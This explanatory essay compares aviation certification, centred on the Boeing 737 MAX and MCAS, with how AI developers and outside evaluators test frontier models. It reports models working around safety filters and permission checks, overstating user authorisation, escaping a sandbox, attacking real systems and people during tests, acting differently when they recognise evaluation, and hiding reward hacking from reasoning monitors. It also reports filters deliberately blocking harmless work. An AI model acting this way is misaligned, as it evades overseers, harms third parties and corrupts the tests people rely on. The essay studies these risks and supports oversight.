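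Many countries do this less well. IATA found that only 63% of investigations into accidents from 2019 to 2023 had produced a report that met the treaty's requirements. The figure was 78% in North America and 19% in Africa.

Investigators can learn from mistakes before anyone is hurt, but only if they hear about them. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a hillside, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same hill. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

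The FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, partly in response. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. Someone who reports an unintentional breach of the rules within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

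### The 737 MAX

In 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with more fuel-efficient engines. Boeing had to choose between designing a new aircraft and putting new engines on the 737, which dated from the 1960s. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the official investigations to explain why Boeing chose to modify the 737. Doing so was faster and cheaper, the FAA could certify the modified plane as a variant of the existing aircraft, and airlines could avoid paying for their pilots to train in simulators.

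The new engines were larger and changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS began as a minor system for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It could move the tail by 0.6 degrees and needed signals from two kinds of sensor to act.

During flight testing, Boeing decided that it needed MCAS at low speeds too. Engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed one of the two triggers, so a single faulty sensor measuring the angle of the oncoming air could now activate the system. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. It could also activate repeatedly, moving the tail further each time.

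The hazard class determined whether the design could rely on one sensor. Boeing classed an unwanted activation as major in normal flight and hazardous in an extreme manoeuvre. If Boeing had classed it as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited that design. Boeing based these classifications on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and start to correct it within about three seconds.

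The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, but had not simulated the sensor fault that would cause the movement. On a real flight, that fault also shook the pilot's control column and produced false warnings about speed and altitude, so the crew had much more to work out. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

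*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing also told regulators that the system already worked on a military tanker, the KC-46. But the two versions differed in important ways. For example, the tanker's version compared two sensors. Boeing did not explain the differences to pilots.

The FAA might have caught the error, but Boeing's employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. Such delegation was normal, and accident rates had fallen for decades under it. Barkett and colleagues argue that this success contributed to the failure, because the FAA came to trust Boeing instead of checking its work. The congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled FAA engineers who raised concerns.

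On 28 October 2018, a sensor fault activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely, but their written report left out some of the most important symptoms. The next morning the same aircraft took off with another crew and crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and reminded pilots how to switch off the motor. In December its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another sensor failure and killed 157 people, bringing the death toll to 346. China grounded the aircraft the next day. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after most other major regulators had done so.

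Boeing had mature processes, trained staff and about fifty years of experience with the 737, and its engineers had completed a hazard assessment for MCAS. The case is therefore strong evidence that maturity inside a company is not sufficient for safety. It is less clear how much an independent check would have helped. The assumption about pilots' reactions was common, and an outside reviewer might have accepted it too. But a reviewer who knew about the ten-second response would have had good reason to object, and the congressional investigators found that Boeing had not told the FAA about that response.

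The wider system performed better than the company, though only after people had died. Both aircraft carried flight recorders, so investigators could identify MCAS's role. Regulators knew where every 737 MAX was and could order airlines to stop flying it. They grounded the fleet for about 20 months in the United States and longer in some other countries. These safeguards did not prevent the second crash, because after the first the FAA had judged a reminder to pilots would be enough for the time being.

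Boeing changed MCAS so it compares both sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. The FAA now requires simulator training for the aircraft. In 2020 Congress passed a law that tightened the FAA's supervision of company employees who do certification work. The law also required the FAA to make manufacturers document more clearly how their systems can fail and how quickly they expect pilots to respond. The FAA included this in its 2024 guidance on hazard classes.

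These reforms dealt mainly with design. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon, though everyone on board survived. The FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day, and within about a month the NTSB reported that the panel had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts meant to hold it in place.

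## How do AI developers test a model, and who checks their work?

An AI developer does most of its own checking and usually decides for itself when a model is ready. It then publishes a system card, a long document describing the tests and the company's conclusions. Boeing also did much of the checking on the 737 MAX itself, but airlines could not fly the aircraft until the FAA had certified it.

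Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September and has more than 200 pages. It probably shows the practice near its best, since two groups of outside raters have placed Anthropic first.

### One model's path to release

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are a single model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, so it has extra protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser protections, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. The company tested several versions of the model, including one with no safeguards, to learn what someone could do after getting past the protections. Aircraft engineers similarly assume that any single part can fail.

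Some of the tests measure dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare experts whom a group would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the lower threshold but not the higher.

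Developers gather part of their evidence by having people attempt difficult tasks with the model's help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for the next version. Of 16 people who worked on a task about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. Yet no submission has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents regularly, agreed that the model was below the higher threshold but asked what score would have put it above. On his account, Anthropic collects the data and then makes a judgement. The FAA, by contrast, sets the acceptable failure rate for each hazard class before a manufacturer begins its analysis.

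Capability tests have only a loose counterpart in the older industries. Aircraft engineers also ask what harm their product could do, but they start from a list of functions they designed, whereas Anthropic has to find out by experiment what its model can do.

Misuse tests are closer to familiar engineering. Testers sent the model harmful requests, singly and in longer conversations, and looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the safeguards. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, though the instructions Anthropic adds in its own app reduced the problem. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Fable. Carmakers similarly test chips by injecting faults. But hardware faults mostly occur at random, so engineers can estimate how often two will coincide, whereas an attacker looks for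 the weakest point and tells others about it.

The model was also Anthropic's strongest release yet at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company therefore set Fable's classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, to block some harmless work as well, which it called a wider safety margin. Nobody can say how far the filters exceed the hardest attack they will meet, so this margin can't be given a number as an aircraft wing's can.

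On a test of running covert influence campaigns, the version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second-tier threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy to distinguish between strong models and because its targets were simulated people. Those are fair reasons to distrust the score. But chip engineers who find a gap in their test coverage normally aim new tests at it before sending the design for manufacture, whereas Anthropic released the model with this question open.

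Other tests look for misalignment, meaning aims or methods that the developer did not intend. In an automated behavioural audit, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept unverifiable claims that someone had authorised an action. It was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit limits or to falsely claim it had finished a task.

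Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5.1 could misbehave undetected if it tried. The model was among the most capable the company had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection and at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A model might recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in service. Chips and aircraft cannot do this, so their makers have no such test.

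Two more of Anthropic's steps have no counterpart in aviation. The company interviewed the model about its own circumstances as part of a welfare assessment, and it had Claude review the company's alignment assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes, but no aviation regulator would accept it as an independent check.

Before release, Anthropic's staff used the model in their own work while the company monitored it. The monitoring caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very occasionally it launched other agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, which could still mean almost a hundred cases in a million outputs. The company thought the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursuing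 an aim of its own. This stage resembles chip engineers' tests of real software on the first chips from the factory, except that the model is already working on the company's own systems rather than on a test bench.

Anthropic made the release decision with input from outside testers. One tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated a low-severity incident. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Its previous rating was "very low", but it became less certain after several incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests.

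Testing continues after release. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and can change or withdraw the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that the company had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026).

The cycle is also fast. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November, ten weeks after version 5.1. To keep up, Anthropic assesses part of a new model's risk by asking what has changed since its last full risk report. The FAA similarly assessed the 737 MAX as a variant of an aircraft it already knew. This method saves much work and is reasonable while the changes are small. It becomes dangerous when several modest changes add up to a different product, as they did with MCAS, the 737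 MAX's flight-control software.

### How complete is the practice?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed what 12 companies promised in the safety frameworks they published after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in high-risk industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Under their scheme, a company should first state how much harm it will accept, and with what probability. It should then choose measurable warning signs and specify which safeguards must be working when each sign appears. If it cannot meet that requirement, it should pause.

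Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most scored near zero on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues also combined the best scores that any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all its competitors' best practices would score 54%, three times the median. The potential gain was greatest in governance, meaning who decides and who checks, where the combined best was 75% and the median 20%. For analysing risk, the figures were only 39% and 17%. One explanation they offer is that companies can copy governance from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed.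 If so, AI companies can already adopt much of what organisational maturity involves, but a company that adopted all of it could still have a poor idea of how dangerous its model is.

The other rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers conduct as well as documents. Published in July, it uses evidence on nine companies gathered up to 3 June, organised into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts used this evidence to grade each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. The table gives the overall result and the two areas closest to testing. "Risk assessment" covers a company's own tests and those it allows outsiders to run, and "safety frameworks" covers its written policy.

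| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

OpenAI narrowly ranked first in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. But the institute urged it to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before its staff used a model widely, rather than afterwards. At xAI, the reviewers found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. A chip company with the same gap would measure how much of a design its tests covered, then send the design to be manufactured whatever the result.

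The institute also surveyed the companies, asking six questions about outside testing before release and three about internal deployment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. The reviewers had only public material on the other four, so a low grade for one of those companies may partly reflect secrecy.

An AI company could object that supporters of stricter practice chose both standards. The 65 criteria follow a risk-management model whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the ratings. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Neither is evidence of how well a company tests its models. The seven experts also weighted the evidence as they saw fit, and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot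 tell how much such indicators affected the results.

The objection is strong against the absolute grades, because a C+ does not measure how likely a model is to cause harm, and no airline regulator has been graded on the same criteria. It is weaker against the 54% figure, because at least one company had already made each of the promises that figure is based on. The rankings are also fairly believable, since the two groups worked separately and both ranked Anthropic first.

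A more basic limit is that Stelling and colleagues checked only whether a document contained a promise, without judging how good the promise was or whether the company kept it. Their scores are also from 2025, and since then several companies have published fuller frameworks and some have weakened their pledges to pause.

### What outside testers get to see

Before the release of Mythos 5.1, the nonprofit METR tested how well the model could do AI research (METR, 2026). METR had access to the model, including its visible reasoning, for ten working days and ran a small number of its own tests. In one, the model carried out open-ended research and wrote a report. Another was a constrained version of a popular contest in AI research and development.

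Most of METR's evidence came from Anthropic, though. The company supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one employee. METR worked unpaid and drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

Anthropic wrote in its system card that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment. This is somewhat reassuring, since METR could have spotted an implausible claim or an obvious gap. But two assessments that rest largely on the same company's measurements will tend to agree even if the measurements are wrong. Chip companies separate designers from testers to avoid this problem.

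Outside testing can also cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, all during tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the real internet.

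Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. The institute published its own report on 4 August. It also tested Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic included the results in that model's system card. The institute can publicise a model's bad behaviour, as it did in August, but it has no legal power to stop a release.

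### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The system card leaves much of the argument about catastrophic risk to a separate document, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). The report resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic makes eight numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely.

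Anthropic supports that last claim with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the details of how it trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. It judges that each makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Its overall verdict, "very unlikely", is stronger than any of these, so the argument works only if the four are at least partly independent. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, which could weaken several of the four at once.

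In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

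The reviewers' agreement is therefore less reassuring than it appears. An argument that a model is too weak to do great harm becomes less convincing with each stronger model, and Anthropic has since released two. Jurkovic and colleagues also described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing and the conclusions stayed the same.

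Evaluators' access soon improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, so that evaluators could understand its systems as well as it does. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

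Boeing never told the FAA about its 737 MAX test pilot's slow response in the simulator, but an outsider with such access to the company might have come across it. Reviewers had already helped bring an incident to light at Anthropic. The company's first search for unauthorised access covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It discovered the fourth in August, while assembling transcripts for METR.

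Three weeks after the announcement, METR published two assessments of a different danger, that AI might speed up the development of more powerful AI so much that people could not keep it safe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had also examined the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026).

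In the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are. They still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself found hard to interpret.

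According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly three times. A few days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and decided that it did not trigger the policy's threshold for this danger, a decision Mowshowitz objected to. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the decision, but it had also revised the threshold in the August risk report. Boeing could not change the hazard classes it used, although it could put a failure in the wrong one.

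### How independent are the evaluators?

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR lacks the independence and staff for that role, and that Anthropic could take away whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if the independence rules for financial auditors applied to the employees who deal with Anthropic.

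Gyges was writing in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's conclusions, so part of the criticism is out of date. The point about authority still holds, because METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors for findings it dislikes. Six people is also a small number for a company that replaces its leading model within ten weeks. METR has shown some independence by criticising both risk reports, but nobody knows what would happen if it concluded that a profitable model was unsafe.

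METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents used inside the companies. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose a more formal system that would grade audits by how much assurance they provide. The lowest level would be a time-limited audit of particular systems. At the highest level, auditors would check a company continuously and in enough depth to catch it if it tried to deceive them. The grades would help readers tell a ten-day test from a deep investigation, since both can be called "independent".

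In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks talk of auditing is premature. A financial auditor checks accounts that follow standard rules, but AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game the benchmark. She therefore wants companies to publish much more of their evidence, so that researchers can work out what a standard should contain. Embedded access does not achieve that when most of the informative evidence stays secret.

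Her argument applies more to some claims than others. An auditor could check today whether a company ran the tests it said it ran, on the version it released, before the date it promised. Aviation relies heavily on that kind of checking for software. But nobody can yet audit whether passing the tests means the model is safe.

### What governments require

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers internal deployment. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the critic Nathan Calvin complains that it has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei replied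 that the company needed flexibility. If Calvin is right, the state may have little to enforce during internal deployment, when a model is first used on real systems.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. From January 2027, it will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The European Union sets more of the content itself. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and they can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a risk-management framework that meets specified criteria. The code is the nearest equivalent to DO-178C, because someone other than the manufacturer writes the list of objectives. Both also concentrate on how a company works rather than on a measured failure rate.

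In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and said that it did not create a licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 within days of its public release. It later restricted an OpenAI model too. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) described the result as licensing in practice. In November, The Information reported that officials would not disclose details of the arrangement (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

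Federal law may go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals before Congress in early December, none of which has become law:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

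All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The present system already has several features of certification. Developers write up evidence, outsiders examine some of it, and the US government has shown that it can take a model off the market. But no regulator certifies that an AI model meets published rules, as the FAA does for aircraft. Outside the EU, companies largely write their own rules, and a developer may use a model internally long before any outsider examines it. When the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5, Anthropic had no published limits to design to that were comparable to the hazard classes Boeing uses.

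The MONITOR Act would come closest to certification, because a company would need permission in advance. Its regulator would still have to decide which results justify approval, and Anthropic and METR could not agree on whether a threshold Anthropic itself wrote had already been crossed.

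## Why is a trained model harder to verify than a chip or an aircraft?

Some of the disagreements between Anthropic and METR are about access and staffing, which a company can fix if it wants to, but it may not be able to fix the others. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic could do what is needed if AI safety mainly takes operational excellence and people who care about it. If the problems go well beyond that, he thinks things look grim for everyone. Which is true depends largely on whether engineers' ways of checking a product still work on a trained model.

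### No complete specification

Engineers can verify a chip's division circuit because it has a complete specification. A general-purpose model may have to write a poem, explain a tax form or run a company's servers for a week, and nobody has written down the right behaviour for all these tasks.

Safety engineers usually avoid the problem by claiming only that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment" (definition quoted in Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). A general-purpose model has no single application, and its environment changes while it works. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) points out that many AI agents run continuously, so corrupted memories, shifts in workload and the delayed effects of their tools build up over time. Existing test environments do not systematically cover failures that develop this slowly.

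Developers write specifications of a kind. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for instance, the model should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A tester can check this by comparing the model's behaviour in the two conditions. Many other instructions call for judgement, so two competent testers could grade the same answer differently.

A specification that covers only part of a model's behaviour can still be useful. Engineers can list things that must never happen, such as an agent sending confidential code outside the company. They can also check the model's output instead of the model itself. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team reports that language models are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale. If a model writes a program and a separate tool proves that the program meets its specification, nobody has to trust the model on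 that point. This works well where someone can state the desired result mathematically, but it does not help with advice to a distressed user or with most of what an agent does during a week on the servers.

### Parts without stated functions

Aircraft engineers can start from a list of functions, and chip engineers can test a divider separately from the rest of the processor. Engineers have no such starting point for a neural network, because training adjusts all its parameters together and nobody assigns a function to any of them.

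Once a model has been trained, interpretability researchers try to work out what its parts do. For years, Anthropic's team aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into meaningful components and describing how those components interact. A complete account proved difficult, and on 3 December Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now puts more weight on work likely to help safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar turn away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

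The researchers have had more success with partial explanations. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own numerical internal activity into readable text. The company now bases some of its monitors for deployed models on tools of this kind, which have also helped its researchers investigate why Claude models attacked real computer systems. Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

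Partial explanations of how a model works are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. A tool can reveal that a model was planning to deceive someone, but when it finds no such plan, it may have missed it. An engineer needs a complete list of an aircraft's parts to claim that no single failure can bring it down, and no one has such a list for a large model.

### Rare failures and heavy use

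Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every ten million conversations, and its developer runs a million test conversations. The chance that the behaviour never appears in the tests is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 90%. In a billion real conversations, the behaviour would occur about 100 times.

Under the 3/p rule from aircraft testing, the developer would need 30 million failure-free conversations to be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below one in ten million. A rate just below that limit would still produce almost 100 failures in a billion conversations. The developer would need three billion failure-free conversations to be 95% confident that the expected number of failures per billion was less than one.

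Neither aircraft makers nor AI developers can show by testing that a system fails only once in a billion hours. Aircraft makers can instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of separate parts, but AI developers cannot, because nobody can list the parts of a trained network.

A model's failures may be unevenly spread, as the Pentium's division errors were. A model could fail once in ten million conversations overall but every day at one company.

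Testers find far more faults per test when they search for them deliberately than when they sample at random. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find as many ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, a largely automated system met the goal in October, almost three months early. But such a search gives no estimate of how many faults remain, just as a chip team's tests of suspected weak points do not produce a failure rate.

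AI can also read far more than people can. After discovering a fourth case in which Claude had broken into a real system during a test, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its evaluations, training environments and other logs. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. A person spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed about 380 years of full-time work. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

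That is an impressive amount of checking, and the chip and aircraft industries had nothing like it in their early years. But Anthropic was looking for a known kind of fault with recognisable signs. Its search would be much weaker evidence about a fault nobody had thought of. The coverage lists that chip engineers use have the same weakness.

### Tests that the model can recognise

A chip's division circuit gives the same answer in a laboratory as in a customer's computer, but a language model may behave differently when tested because its output depends on everything in its input, including signs that it is being tested.

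On 2 December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties people rely on to oversee AI systems are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's account of the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

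A model can identify a situation as a likely test and still behave as it normally would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) therefore distinguishes evaluation awareness from "evaluation invariance". Testers need a model to have evaluation invariance, which means that it behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested.

Evidence suggests that recent models sometimes act differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic used tools that read internal activity to examine transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2. It judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that the company did not estimate the direction or size of the change in the model's choices, so readers cannot correct the audit's results for the effect.

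*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment in which the environment tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra sentence telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it, compared with 57% and 53% for Fable 5.1. The work took only a couple of days, peralice calls it very tentative, and the figures come from a single environment. But the newer model behaved much better when told that its behaviour was being measured, and that kind of change would make a safety test misleading.

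After Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during an AISI test in July, both Anthropic and AISI found that newer models behaved better in similar conditions. They disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either cause would produce the same test results.

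The most promising response is to make tests harder to tell from real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. AISI reports that models considered that they might be under test substantially less often in this simulation than with the Anthropic tool on which it was built. Inside the simulation, the researchers also ran anonymised tasks from AISI staff's own use of Claude. Because these tasks were real, a model that still noticed the test was probably reacting to the simulated surroundings.

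Those results are encouraging, but they come from 2025 models, whereas the 96% figure comes from a much newer one. Realistic tests are also hardest to build for the most important behaviours. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests earlier this year, Mythos Preview's internal reasoning included the possibility that it was being tested. Test awareness was especially high in scenarios about resisting shutdown or acting with great independence. Such situations are rare in ordinary work, so they can be a clue that a test is under way.

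Models also make the opposite mistake and take real people for simulated ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the conditions of the July incident, in which the model had attacked people unconnected with the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to have believed that nothing was real. Developers can still learn a good deal from a failed test, even though a pass is less informative than it used to be.

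### Training against a check

Most leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it, usually with the help of another model, to look for signs of trouble. This is one of their best checks, although they can spoil it by accident.

Google described such an accident in October, in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) and the longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, a model earns a reward for completing tasks, and it sometimes finds a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Google mistakenly applied its penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The company then measured the effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model.

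According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while hacking-related terms in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Someone who counted hacking-related terms in the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

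This could happen without the model planning to hide anything, because training strengthens whatever scores well. A model that takes a shortcut is penalised if it mentions the shortcut and keeps the reward if it doesn't. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

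Chip teams can also focus too much on a measure, for example by adding tests that find no bugs just to meet a coverage target. But the circuit does not change to suit the tests, whereas a model in training does, through many small adjustments.

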